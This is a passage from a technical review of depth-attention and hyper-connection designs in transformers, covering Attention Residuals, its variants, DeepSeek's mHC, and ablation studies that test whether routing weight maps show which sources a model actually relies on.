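| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Update 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Update 2 | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
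| Update 3 | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.83 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 5.59, gives the shares. The mixture is about (0.74, 0.21). The embedding has the largest share, but update 3 contributes a longer vector because its source is twice as long and normalisation stops that length from affecting the score.

The query is the same for every token, so differences between tokens come from the keys. For a token whose embedding is (−1, 1), with the other three sources unchanged, the embedding's share drops to 0.19. The share of update 3 rises from 0.29 to 0.52, even though its vector and score are the same. A map averaged over the two tokens would show 0.36 for the embedding and 0.41 for update 3, which are not close to the shares for either token.

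The length of the query controls how concentrated the shares are. Doubling the query to (1.6, 0.6) raises the embedding's share for the first token from 0.54 to 0.74. With a query of zero, every score is zero and each source gets a share of 0.25.

The Kimi Team starts every query at zero to prevent unstable training. The softmax then gives every input an equal share, so a map drawn at the start is as dense as possible, whatever the network later learns. Early maps will look dense for the same reason. MUDDFormer's map starts with one entry per row. Both starting maps describe a standard transformer, because normalisation cancels the difference between equal shares and weights of 1.

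### What competition does to a row

Softmax shares sum to one, so a share can be small because its source scored low or because another source scored very high. The update 3 example shows the same effect in reverse.

The number of sources also affects how large each share is. Suppose one source scores 3 points above all the others, which are tied. Its share is 0.87 with four sources and 0.39 with 32. The score gap is the same in both cases, but the deeper row, which has more sources, looks much less selective.

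Similar sources also flatten a row. If one source scores 2 and three others score 0, the first gets a share of 0.71. Adding an exact copy of that source gives each copy 0.42. The highest share has fallen, although 83% of the total now goes to the same vector. A network with free weights could put all the weight on one copy, but a softmax can't, because identical keys get identical scores.

A source with a large weight can also contribute little if its vector is short. The Kimi Team reports that some sources receive a high weight whatever the token, and compares them to attention sinks, the tokens that ordinary attention heads attend to by default. Measuring the lengths of these sources' vectors would show whether some contribute little, as BERT's separator token does.

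The softmax in Attention Residuals also rules out negative weights, but a network can still subtract the embedding if a sublayer produces an update that points against it and later sublayers include that update. Subtraction appears as negative entries in DenseFormer's late rows. In Attention Residuals, it would happen inside the updates and so would not appear in the map.

The Kimi Team tested the design without competition between scores by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The validation loss was 1.741, against 1.737 with the softmax and 1.766 for a standard model. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the softmax's gain of 0.029 lowers perplexity by about 3%.) The team attributes the softmax's small advantage to sharper selection. The sigmoid version kept 86% of the softmax's gain, so a good network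 doesn't need the sparsity that competition produces.

### Sources that are sums of layers

The full version of Attention Residuals has to keep every update for every token. This adds little overhead in small training runs, but large models spread their layers over many chips, and each update would have to be sent to every chip that holds later layers. The block version reduces this traffic by adding up the updates within each group of sublayers and keeping only the total.

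In the 48-billion-parameter model, each block has six sublayers. Sublayer 19, the first in block 4, takes as its sources the embedding and the totals of blocks 1 to 3. Sublayer 20 has those four sources plus the update from sublayer 19. By sublayer 24, the fifth source is the sum of the updates from sublayers 19 to 23. Each total gets a single share, so the network can't use one update from a finished block without the other five.

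This makes rows harder to compare. The first sublayer of a block has no column for the current block, so its nearest source is the entire previous block.

Larger blocks gradually reduce the benefit. In a 32-sublayer network, the full version had a loss of 1.737, compared with 1.746 for blocks of four and 1.753 for blocks of 16. With a single block of 32, each sublayer can only set the balance between the embedding and the sum of all updates so far. This still reduced the loss to 1.757, nearly a third of the full version's improvement, so control over the embedding alone helps, whatever the size of the other entries. The gap between the full and block versions shrank to 0.001 at the largest model size where the Kimi Team compared them.

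The Kimi Team found that the block version adds less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to text generation time. Later models have adopted the design: *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses blocks of eight sublayers, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* credits Kimi K3 with showing that Attention Residuals works at trillion-parameter scale.

### The Kimi Team's maps

The 48-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and matched or beat an otherwise identical standard model on all 15 reported tests. But the maps in *Attention Residuals* come from a smaller network, with 16 transformer layers and about 88 billion training tokens. The four maps show averages over tokens for the full and block versions, with separate maps for the inputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers. Each transformer layer adds two sources, so in the full version the diagonal moves two columns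 to the right with every row.

Most sublayers give their largest share of weight to the most recent source, which is the preceding attention output for a feed-forward sublayer and the preceding feed-forward output for an attention sublayer. But layer 4 draws on some of the earliest sources, and in the block version, layers 15 and 16 draw on much earlier sources. The embedding keeps a noticeable share at all depths, mainly in attention sublayers. Attention sublayers also spread their weight more widely than feed-forward sublayers, which favor recent sources.

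The block version has the same three features. The Kimi Team calls its weights sharper and more decisive, and suggests that compressing updates into blocks acts as a mild constraint that preserves the essential pathways. Some of that sharpness comes from having fewer sources, since at most nine share the total weight, compared with up to 32 without blocks. Dividing each weight by the value it would have if its row were split equally would show how much of the sharpness remains after accounting for this.

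Training results for the same network help to interpret these maps.

| Variant | Loss |
|---|---|
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Standard transformer | 1.766 |
| Embedding and the last eight updates only | 1.764 |
| Fixed weights on all updates | 1.749 |
| Attention Residuals, full | 1.737 |
| The same, with queries computed from the token | 1.731 |

The variant in the third row keeps the most prominent parts of the map, the embedding column and a wide band along the diagonal, but loses 93% of the gain. DenseFormer's map-based design failed in a similar way. The restriction is harsher here, though, because a DenseFormer state contains all earlier updates, while in this variant an update is directly available for only eight sublayers. After that, it affects the network only through the outputs of sublayers that used it. The network still did slightly better than a standard transformer, in which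 every update remains in the sum. Direct access to the middle of the network is therefore unnecessary for matching the standard design, but most of the improvement over it depends on that access.

The Kimi Team takes DenseFormer's poor result as a sign that weights need to depend on the input. But the team's own fixed-weight variant achieved 59% of the full gain, which casts doubt on this explanation. Some other difference must separate the variant from DenseFormer. One candidate is that the variant mixes before every sublayer, so attention and feed-forward sublayers can have different weights, while DenseFormer mixes once per transformer layer. This would matter if the two kinds of sublayer need different sources, as the maps suggest.

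### Attention reads broadly, feed-forward narrowly

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* is the best check on the difference between sublayers, because another group trained a larger model with a related design. The mapped model has 10 billion parameters, 15 transformer layers and eight blocks. It gives every sublayer four queries and four versions of each source. One version is the unchanged source, and the other three blend it with the same source at preceding tokens, over windows of 4, 8 and 12 tokens. Each query computes its own shares, and a final step combines the four mixtures.

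As in the Kimi Team's network, attention sublayers spread their shares across many sources, with substantial shares going to the embedding and early blocks. Feed-forward sublayers concentrate their shares on fewer sources. Many give large shares to the current or most recent block, which produces a band near the diagonal. Some at different depths give large shares to the same block, which produces vertical bands.

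The four versions also differ from one another. In the feed-forward maps, sublayers beyond the first block draw on the embedding mainly through the 4-token and 8-token versions. The 4-token and 12-token versions have a strong band at block 6, while the 8-token version puts more weight on block 7.

These last two features are based on very few cells. Each block has four sublayers, so block 7 consists of layers 13 and 14, and only three feed-forward sublayers can read it. Two of those read it while it is still incomplete, when it is also the nearest source. Only five can read block 6. A vertical band only three or five cells long is hard to tell apart from the diagonal. The embedding column is much longer, so the differences there are more credible.

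The maps also show shares from before the final combining step, which gives each version its own weight for every token, so a version with a striking map could contribute little. Replacing the learned combination with a plain average raised the loss only from 1.847 to 1.851, so the exact combination doesn't seem to matter much for overall performance. The blending matters more, because without it, four queries reading identical sources had a loss of 1.862, only slightly better than the 1.867 of single-query Attention Residuals.

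### States or updates as sources

*Delta Attention Residuals* argues that depth attention works badly when the sources are states. Neighbouring states share most of their content, so they get similar scores and the softmax gives them similar weights. The paper calls this routing collapse. In a 28-layer model with about 0.6 billion parameters, the largest attention weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers when the sources were states, but stayed around 0.6 when they were updates.

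The argument is sound but limited, since identical sources do have to split their share. A top share of 0.2 among 28 sources isn't close to uniform, contrary to what the paper suggests, because equal shares would be 0.036. The top share may also fall with depth partly because the number of sources grows. If the top source always scored 1.9 points above the others, and the others were tied, its share would be 0.69 with four sources and 0.20 with 28. The number of sources can't explain the difference between the two designs, though, because both have about the same number at each depth.

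A second change might explain the difference. The version with updates adds its mixture to the running sum, while the version with states replaces the sum with its mixture. A layer that keeps the running sum can put 0.6 of its mixture weight on one old update and still receive everything in the sum. If the mixture is the whole input, the same choice leaves 0.4 for everything else. None of the five designs compared replaced the sum with a mixture of updates, as the Kimi Team's design does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing updates rather than states from the effect of keeping the sum.

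The baseline's sources are also unclear. The paper's equations define them as running sums that start from the embedding, but the code it reprints from the Kimi Team restarts the sum at every block boundary. With one layer per block, each source would then be a single layer's update. If the baseline followed the code, overlap between states can't explain its flat rows.

At 7.6 billion parameters, the baseline in *Delta Attention Residuals* had a perplexity of 18.58, worse than the 17.43 of a standard transformer and the 16.00 of the version with updates. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* found instead that the Kimi Team's design improved results at 28 billion parameters, raising the average score on 12 tests from 44.6% to 49.4%. The flat maps in *Delta Attention Residuals* are therefore weak evidence about the original design. They do show how much the columns matter, because a row of weights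 can look evenly spread when the states are similar, even if the layer isn't using many different things.

The paper also converts an existing model by fine-tuning it. In this conversion, the version with updates has one additional source, which starts as a vector of zeros. A layer's share can go to this null source when no earlier update is useful. The average top share in the converted model was 0.87. If that figure counts the null source, some of the apparent selectivity could come from layers that add nothing from earlier updates.

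### One layer applied 32 times

*Depth-Recurrent Attention Mixture (Dreamer)* (Knupp, Metzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that applies a single layer repeatedly. At each step, depth attention takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the token's earlier states and adds it to the current state. The model computes queries, keys and values from the states, and marks the queries and keys with the step number. No step has its own learned query, so differences in attention weights between steps must come from the states and the step numbers. Because the weights multiply transformed copies, even a large weight doesn't show that a large part of the original state is passed on.

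The map averages the shares over 1,000 sequences for a model with 32 steps. Early steps draw mostly on the first few. The pattern is more varied in the steps that follow, then later steps draw on the middle ones again, and the final output draws on middle and late steps. Some steps form tight clusters, with abrupt changes between patterns.

Knupp and colleagues call this analysis descriptive and leave causal tests to later work. Depth attention raised the 32-step model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 47.6% to 51.4%. It lowered the 16-step model's accuracy from 45.7% to 43.4%, although perplexity improved.

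### Which patterns recur

The designs differ in whether the mixture is a layer's whole input or is added to the running sum, and this affects where the large weights appear.

| Design | Sources | Role of the mixture | Prominent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUDDFormer | States | Whole input | State after layer 1, for values |
| Attention Residuals | Updates or block totals | Whole input | Latest source, embedding |
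| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | Block totals, partly blended across tokens | Whole input | Broad for attention, recent blocks for feed-forward |
| Delta Attention Residuals | Updates or block totals | Added to the sum | A few early outputs, embedding |
| Dreamer | States | Added to the sum | First steps, later the middle ones |

Strong local weight is common, but it seems to depend on whether the mixture replaces the running sum or is added to it. In Attention Residuals, a sublayer can read the latest update only by giving it a share of the weight. In *Delta Attention Residuals* and Dreamer, the running sum already contains that update at full weight, so the softmax can favour earlier layers, and in the reported patterns it does. An empty diagonal in an additive design therefore doesn't mean that layers make no use of the latest update.

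All five read from the bottom of the network, although not always from the same source. The softmax designs that read updates favour the embedding itself, while MUDDFormer's values favour the state after layer 1 and Dreamer's early steps favour the first few states. The single-block experiment supports this pattern without relying on a map, because a separate share for the embedding improved the loss when it was the only thing the network could set. The size of the column's entries still depends on the design. DenseFormer has negative late entries, which are impossible under a softmax because every share is above zero.

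The contrast between attention and feed-forward sublayers appears in both sets of maps that show them separately. The Kimi Team suggests that attention routes information across layers while feed-forward sublayers work locally. The order of the sublayers could explain part of the contrast more simply. A feed-forward sublayer comes directly after attention, and it can immediately process what the token has just gathered from other tokens only if it gives attention's output a large share. Both networks use this order and start from equal shares, so they can't show whether the contrast would remain if the two sublayers ran in parallel. MUDDFormer can't settle this either, because its feed-forward sublayers have no mixture of their own, and the value maps show only that attention uses very early states when they are available.

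## Does a large share mark an important source?

A trained model's shares may not show which sources the model relies on. In June 2026 Aydin Javadov tested this on two small language models in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* In the feed-forward sublayers of one model, the embedding's share of the routing mass was less than half the current state's, yet removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current state.

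### A tidy map with nothing learned in it

Both models have about 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One learned depth attention from the start of training, using the block version of Attention Residuals. The other is an ordinary transformer, which Javadov loaded into the same code so that it also produced a table of shares. The code accompanies Luo and Cai's *Open Attention Residuals* (2025). (That date must be a slip, since the method appeared in March 2026.)

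An ordinary transformer has no learned queries for depth attention. The code sets them to zero, so every source scores zero, and then adds 3 to the score of the current state. With $S$ sources, the current state's share is

$$\frac{e^3}{S-1+e^3}$$

and every other source gets $1/(S-1+e^3)$. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the current state's share is 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight. The first four layers have two sources, the next four have three, and so on up to eight, which gives an average of 0.840. Javadov measured exactly 0.840, in attention and feed-forward sublayers alike. The formula also reproduces the smaller masses he measured, such as 0.042 for the embedding.

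Training played no part in this model's pattern of connections. On a map, the model would still seem to rely heavily on recent layers and to have a weak, steady connection to the embedding. The pattern would also be the same for every text, which readers could mistake for robustness.

The ordinary model may still use its layers selectively, in ways these shares can't show. *Do ResNets Route?* describes image networks that have no routing weights. Switching off different sets of residual branches in these networks revealed that different inputs depend on different sets.

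*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that grades pain in sheep from their faces. Almost all the structure in the model's attention map came from a fixed mask, although the map's neat organisation by facial region seemed to show the model using clinical descriptions. The weights within each region were close to uniform. Removing the attention component lowered kappa, a measure of agreement, by 0.010, well within the variation between test splits.

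Training can also produce a map dominated by the latest source. When Luo and Cai fine-tuned ordinary models to use depth attention, the weights collapsed onto the most recent layer. When the bonus for the current state was trainable, training increased it. A learned map can therefore look like a preset one, and telling them apart requires comparing the trained parameters with their starting values.

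### Removing a group of sources

Javadov divided the sources into four groups: the embedding, the current state, the latest completed block, and all older completed blocks. He then ran a mask-and-renormalise ablation, removing one group at a time by setting its shares to zero and dividing the remaining shares by their sum.

Suppose the embedding has a share of 0.2, the older blocks 0.3, the latest completed block 0.1 and the current state 0.4. Removing the embedding leaves a total of 0.8, so the other shares become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Removing the current state instead leaves 0.6, and the embedding's share rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

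Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, had used the same operation on attention over words and sentences. They renormalised because the mixture would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Renormalising makes little difference in Attention Residuals, because each sublayer normalises its mixture anyway. The ablation matters there because it changes the mixture's direction.

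The test consisted of 200 short retrieval prompts. Each pairs two to four first names with values, such as colours or animals, and then asks for the value paired with one of the names. The model's answer is whichever of four options it gives the highest probability. The wrong options come from the same prompt where possible, so the model has to match the value to the name.

Guessing at random among the four answers would be right 25% of the time. Guessing only among values that appear in the prompt would raise that to about 36%, if the three prompt lengths are equally common. The trained depth-attention model scored 54% and the ordinary one 56%, so both could do the task, though not well.

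Javadov also measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. A drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 6.38 divides it by about 590.

In the ordinary model, removing the current state increased the loss by 8.24 and lowered accuracy to 30.5%. Removing any other group increased the loss by at most 0.02. Keeping only the current state increased it by 0.015, as expected, since each sublayer then receives the input it had during training.

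### Mass and damage in the trained model

Removing the embedding worsened performance by 7.25 in the trained depth-attention model, compared with 0.001 in the ordinary model. Removing the current state worsened it by 4.17, and removing the older blocks by 1.80. Javadov then repeated the ablations in attention or feed-forward sublayers only. The table compares the performance drops with routing mass, and includes the mass each group would have if all sources in a row had equal shares.

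| Source group | Mass with equal shares | Attention: mass | Attention: cost | Feed-forward: mass | Feed-forward: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.335 | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current state | 0.245 | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The embedding gets a similar share of the connection weight in both kinds of sublayer, but removing it from the feed-forward sublayers harmed the model about fifty times as much as removing it from the other kind. Its share in the feed-forward sublayers is slightly below an equal share, so a map corrected for the number of sources would show no preference for it.

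Javadov concludes that average routing weights do not predict the causal results, but the table supports a weaker claim. Mass roughly indicated which groups mattered here, but it was a very poor guide to how much they mattered. In both kinds of sublayer, the two groups with the most mass are also the two whose removal does the most damage, though in reverse order. For attention, their masses are also nearly tied.

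The shares and the ablation effects also cover different prompts and tokens. The shares come only from the final answer token of solved prompts. The ablation effects are averages over all 200 prompts, and Javadov restricted the ablations by source, sublayer and depth, but not by token. The embedding may have had much larger shares at the tokens where the names and values first appeared. Measuring the shares there might remove some of the mismatch.

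Removing the latest completed block had no detectable effect on performance, although the block has about 0.09 of the mass. The model changed its choice on 9% of the prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out. It got one more prompt right, which raised accuracy from 54% to 54.5%.

### Three effects at different depths

Javadov also split the network into thirds and repeated the ablations in each. Three effects stood out:

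- Removing the embedding from early feed-forward sublayers cost 6.38, and removing it from later ones cost almost nothing.
- Removing the current state cost 2.32 in early attention and 1.12 in early feed-forward sublayers.
- Removing the older blocks cost 1.73 in late attention and at most 0.08 elsewhere.

He suggests that early feed-forward sublayers bring in content from the embedding, early attention sublayers read the current state, and late attention sublayers occasionally read from earlier blocks.

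Some of this pattern follows from the design. Only the last of the nine layers in the early third has an older block to read, so removing older blocks could hardly have affected that third. Late layers have three to five older blocks to read. In the first four layers, the embedding and the current state are the only sources, so removing one leaves the other as the entire mixture.

The early effect of the current state needs cautious interpretation, because early layers can evidently be sensitive to losing that state even without learned routing. In the ordinary model, removing it from the early layers had an effect of 2.71 in attention sublayers and 7.37 in feed-forward sublayers, but no more than 0.32 in any later third.

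Only early feed-forward sublayers needed the embedding, and only late attention sublayers needed the older blocks. This contrast is harder to explain by the number of sources, which is the same for both sublayers in a layer. In the Kimi Team's maps, however, the embedding stood out mainly in attention, which suggests that a source can be more prominent in one kind of sublayer even when it is more important in the other.

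### Why mass and effect differ

One possible reason is the length of a source's vector, which affects its contribution but not its share. BERT gives its separator token large weights, but the token's vectors are short, and Kobayashi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changing those weights didn't affect BERT's predictions. They also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not smaller weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with weight. Javadov doesn't report vector lengths for his sources, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch they explain.

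A source's importance also depends on its direction. Suppose two sources contribute (10, 0) and (0, 1) to a mixture, and the sublayer responds only to the second number. Removing the first source removes nearly all of the mixture's length but none of the information the sublayer uses. The output could still change, because normalisation would make the second number larger. Similarly, an embedding with a modest share could be the only source from which an early layer can clearly identify the word.

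Two sources with the same content can also substitute for each other, so removing one does harm only if the other is removed too. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't show that a source carried nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives constructed examples in which inserting information through any single carrier changes the result, but removing any single carrier doesn't prevent that change.

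Substitution plausibly explains the result for the latest completed block. The ordinary model worked almost perfectly with only the current state, so its current state must contain the full running sum, including the latest block's updates. If the same is true of the trained model, most of the latest block's content is still available elsewhere when that block is removed. But removing the embedding greatly reduces performance, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete, because a full running sum would contain the embedding too. A more direct test would be to remove the latest block and the current state together, then compare the drop in performance with the drops from removing each alone.

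An ablation can also do damage by giving a sublayer an unfamiliar input. In the ordinary model, removing the current state from the feed-forward sublayers alone did more damage (8.82) than removing it from both kinds of sublayer (8.24). The damage therefore can't depend only on how much information the network lost. Some of it comes from how the altered sublayers interact with the rest of the network.

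### How far the result goes

Javadov tested one trained model, so a second training run could have learned different routes. Javadov also tested no intermediate case, such as an ordinary model fine-tuned with depth attention or a model trained with its depth weights frozen. Without one, the comparison can't establish whether the results depend on training from scratch or only on training depth attention at all.

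The embedding may matter more in this task than in others because every answer is a word that the model has to copy exactly. Writing an essay or solving an equation could depend more on what later layers compute. The model also gets 46% of these simple prompts wrong, so it may have learned only part of the retrieval process, and the routes that matter could change as it improves.

As Javadov acknowledges, the ablation tests whether the model relies on a route, not whether the information on that route is useful. One could test the information by keeping the embedding's share unchanged but replacing its vector with one from a different prompt. If the answer changes to match the other prompt, the model used what the vector contained. If the probability falls for every answer, the replacement may have only disrupted the computation.

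### The older dispute over attention

Researchers had already debated whether ordinary attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined text classifiers that read words with an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, and then use attention to combine the resulting vectors. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

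Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

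Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce those weights. And some tasks hardly needed attention. A news classifier scored 0.960 instead of 0.964 on F1, a measure of accuracy, when every attention weight was fixed at the same value, so that task was a poor test of whether the weights were meaningful.

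On medical records for diabetes, a simpler model that read each word on its own scored 0.753 with the LSTM's learned weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words were useful, even if other weights could have produced the same predictions.

The two sides' results are fairly compatible, because a weight can be a useful clue without being the only possible explanation or an accurate measure of effect. Serrano and Smith's removal tests support this view. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the classifier's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic, which is another case of substitution.

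The similarity of the sources seems to matter in this dispute too. An LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, much as a state in a residual network contains earlier updates. When Jain and Wallace used a model that encoded each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes LSTMs modified to make their vectors more distinct. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs significantly, but changed an ordinary LSTM's outputs little. Maps of depth attention may also be more informative when the sources overlap less.

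### What a causal claim needs besides a map

A map of learned connection weights needs to be compared with the weights that the design or starting values would produce without training. The shares also need to come from the same tokens, sublayers and depths as the ablation, and to be reported with the lengths of the weighted vectors. If the shares and the ablation results are averaged over different parts of the computation, that difference may explain a gap between a source's share and its effect.

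The ablation needs to be compared with a change of the same size to the mixture in a random direction, which would show how much damage any disturbance of that size causes. Removing sources in pairs would help find those that can substitute for each other. Sources could also be replaced instead of removed. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads with short programs and measures how the model's behaviour changes, which avoids treating attention weights as explanations.

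A claim about why one design works better than another needs an experiment that changes only the proposed cause. *Delta Attention Residuals* attributed flat weights to overlapping sources. In a follow-up, Luo, Cai and Hu accepted that Attention Residuals already uses updates as sources. They now consider the flat weights a symptom, and attribute their design's advantage to adding the mixture to the running sum instead of replacing the sum.

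Any pattern also needs to recur in other training runs. For *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 24 image classifiers to test whether evenly spread shares signal a wrong answer better than the model's confidence does alone. The result appeared significant in one network (p = 0.038), but two more runs of the same design gave p-values of 0.477 and 0.699.

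The choice of control mattered as much as the number of runs. A predictor that used the spread of the shares in each layer did better than the same predictor with the spreads shuffled between images, but worse than one that used only the model's confidence. With the shuffled control alone, the shares would have seemed to add useful information.

When a test finds no effect, researchers need to know whether it could have detected one. Liang and colleagues added effects of known size to simulated data, and at the largest size their predictor recovered only 24% to 59% of the possible improvement. Researchers could run a similar check on Javadov's 200 prompts by making a model depend on the latest completed block by a known amount and measuring how much of that dependence the ablation detects.

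## Networks with several residual streams

Some recent language models use hyper-connections, a design that runs several residual streams side by side. Each sublayer has learned weights for reading from the streams, writing to them and mixing them. The models don't store a weight for any pair of layers, so mapping the weights between layers requires multiplying these steps together. The most detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model with four streams. In its upper half, the streams hardly mix, and removing the little mixing that remains does little harm. This doesn't show that the streams are redundant, because a network can use separate streams without mixing them.

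### Reading, writing and mixing

The design of Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, starts with several copies of the embedding, one per stream. At each sublayer, a read map with one number per stream combines the streams into a single input vector. The sublayer computes its update as usual, and a write map, again with one number per stream, adds a multiple of the update to each stream. Meanwhile a square matrix, the mixer, replaces each stream with a weighted sum of all of them. If $X_l$ holds the streams after sublayer $l$, one per row, then

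$$X_l = M_l\,X_{l-1} + w_l\,F_l(r_l\,X_{l-1})$$

where $r_l$ is the read map, $w_l$ the write map and $M_l$ the mixer. With one stream and every number equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual rule.

The sublayer still processes one vector per token, so extra streams add little computation. In a one-billion-parameter model with fixed weights, four streams add only 768 parameters. The network can also compute the maps from the current streams, so that they depend on the token.

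Zhu and colleagues trained the token-dependent version on 500 billion tokens. The ordinary model had a validation loss of 2.811. The new design was slightly worse with one stream, at 2.819, but its loss fell to 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. The benefit therefore comes from having more than one stream, and four streams provide most of it.

Training starts with identity mixers and with write maps that send each update equally to all streams. Each sublayer initially reads one stream, and successive sublayers rotate through the streams. Since all the streams are still identical, the untrained network is equivalent to a standard transformer. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the read maps and mixers at these starting values, the four-stream model's loss rose from 2.781 to 2.802, which removed 70% of its advantage. Fixing only the write maps raised the loss to 2.783.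 Because they fixed the read maps and mixers at the same time, the experiment can't show whether the advantage depended on learned mixing or only on learned read maps.

### Multiplying along the path

A layer-to-layer weight follows from the update rule. The update from sublayer $i$ enters the streams in the proportions given by $w_i$. Every later mixer redistributes it, and the read map of sublayer $l$ collects what has arrived. The weight of that update in the input of sublayer $l$ is

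$$W(l,i) = r_l\,M_{l-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,w_i$$

which can be called the path weight. If $l$ comes directly after $i$, there are no mixers in between and the weight is just $r_l\,w_i$. The columns of the resulting map are separate updates, so each path weight is already a total.

Take two streams, with a write map of (1, 0.5), a read map of (0.8, 0.2) and a mixer with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). With no mixer in between, the path weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. One mixer turns the amounts in the two streams from (1, 0.5) into (0.95, 0.55), and the path weight becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. Each further mixer shrinks the difference between the streams by a fifth, so after $k$ of them the weight is

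$$0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.8^k$$

This gives 0.80 after five mixers and 0.77 after ten. As the number of mixers grows, both streams approach 0.75 of the update, the average of 1 and 0.5. The read map then gets 0.75 however it weights the streams, because its weights sum to one.

When the maps depend on the token, the write and read maps should be multiplied for each token before averaging. Averaging the maps first can give the wrong path weight. Suppose half the tokens write an update only to stream 1 and later read only stream 1, while the other half use stream 2 in the same way. The path weight is 1 for every token, but the average write and read maps are both (0.5, 0.5), and their product is 0.5.

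*Depth Memory* describes the streams as a memory that sublayers write to, with the mixers determining how its contents change between reads. Unlike the stored sources in Attention Residuals, this memory has a fixed size. Forty updates share four streams, so a later sublayer can't freely select an individual update.

### The first derived map

Zhu and colleagues did this multiplication for a four-stream model with one billion parameters, running random validation text through it. The map is shaped like the Greek letter Λ. One arm is a band of large weights along the diagonal, because most sublayers draw mainly on the few outputs just before them. The other arm is a set of columns at the left edge, for very early outputs that most later sublayers still use.

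The embedding contributes to most sublayers but hardly at all to the final output. The near-zero entry for the output measures the embedding's total contribution, so the stored copies of the embedding cancel before the output. The original design allows this because its weights can be negative. DenseFormer's late rows were weaker evidence of such cancellation because their negative entries were direct weights on states, not totals.

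Attention outputs in the lower half of the network have few long-range connections, while feed-forward outputs have many. One feed-forward sublayer (number 12) takes almost nothing from the attention sublayer directly before it. This differs from the maps in Attention Residuals, where feed-forward sublayers usually gave the preceding attention output their largest share. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two sublayers could run in parallel, which would be easy to test in the trained model.

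### Mixers that preserve the average

The path weight contains a product of mixers, so small amplifications compound. If each of 86 mixers lengthened a signal by 10%, the signal would end up about 3,600 times as long. Li, Sha and Yang (2026) recount in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that, in training runs with 27 billion parameters, the DeepSeek team measured gains of around 1,000 and sudden jumps in the loss.

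The team's remedy was manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents as a way to keep signals stable across layers. The mixer must be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. The mixer in the two-stream example already meets this condition. In mHC, the network exponentiates a table of learned scores, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times over, which makes the matrix approximately doubly stochastic. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) get an exactly doubly stochastic matrix by averaging permutation matrices, which reorder the streams. That works well for four streams, which have 24 possible orders, but eight streams have 40,320.

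Under the constraint, the average of the streams passes through every mixer unchanged, so it behaves like an ordinary residual stream. Li and colleagues prove that each mixer multiplies the differences between streams by at most one minus the number of streams times the smallest entry. In the two-stream example this is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, the same one-fifth reduction as before. The effect builds up even when the entries are small. With four streams and no entry below 0.02, the product of 30 mixers has every entry within 0.091 of 0.25. Among mixers without negative entries, only permutations preserve the differences completely, including the identity, which leaves every stream where it is.

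This limits what an mHC weight map can look like. After enough mixing, the path weight depends only on how much an update wrote in total and how much the later sublayer reads in total. The distant sources then have the same order by weight in every later row, however different the rows' read maps are.

The embedding's column is even less informative. Every stream starts as a full copy of the embedding, and mixing identical copies with weights that sum to one leaves them unchanged. The embedding's path weight is therefore the sum of the read weights, whatever the mixers do. The read and write weights in mHC are also always positive, so the map can't have negative entries. If the network removes the current token's embedding before the output, it has to do so inside the updates, as in Attention Residuals.

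### The four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash

Zhao and colleagues recorded the read maps, write maps and mixers at all 86 sublayers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model has 43 layers, numbered from 0, and uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token. It was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, much more training than most networks with published maps received.

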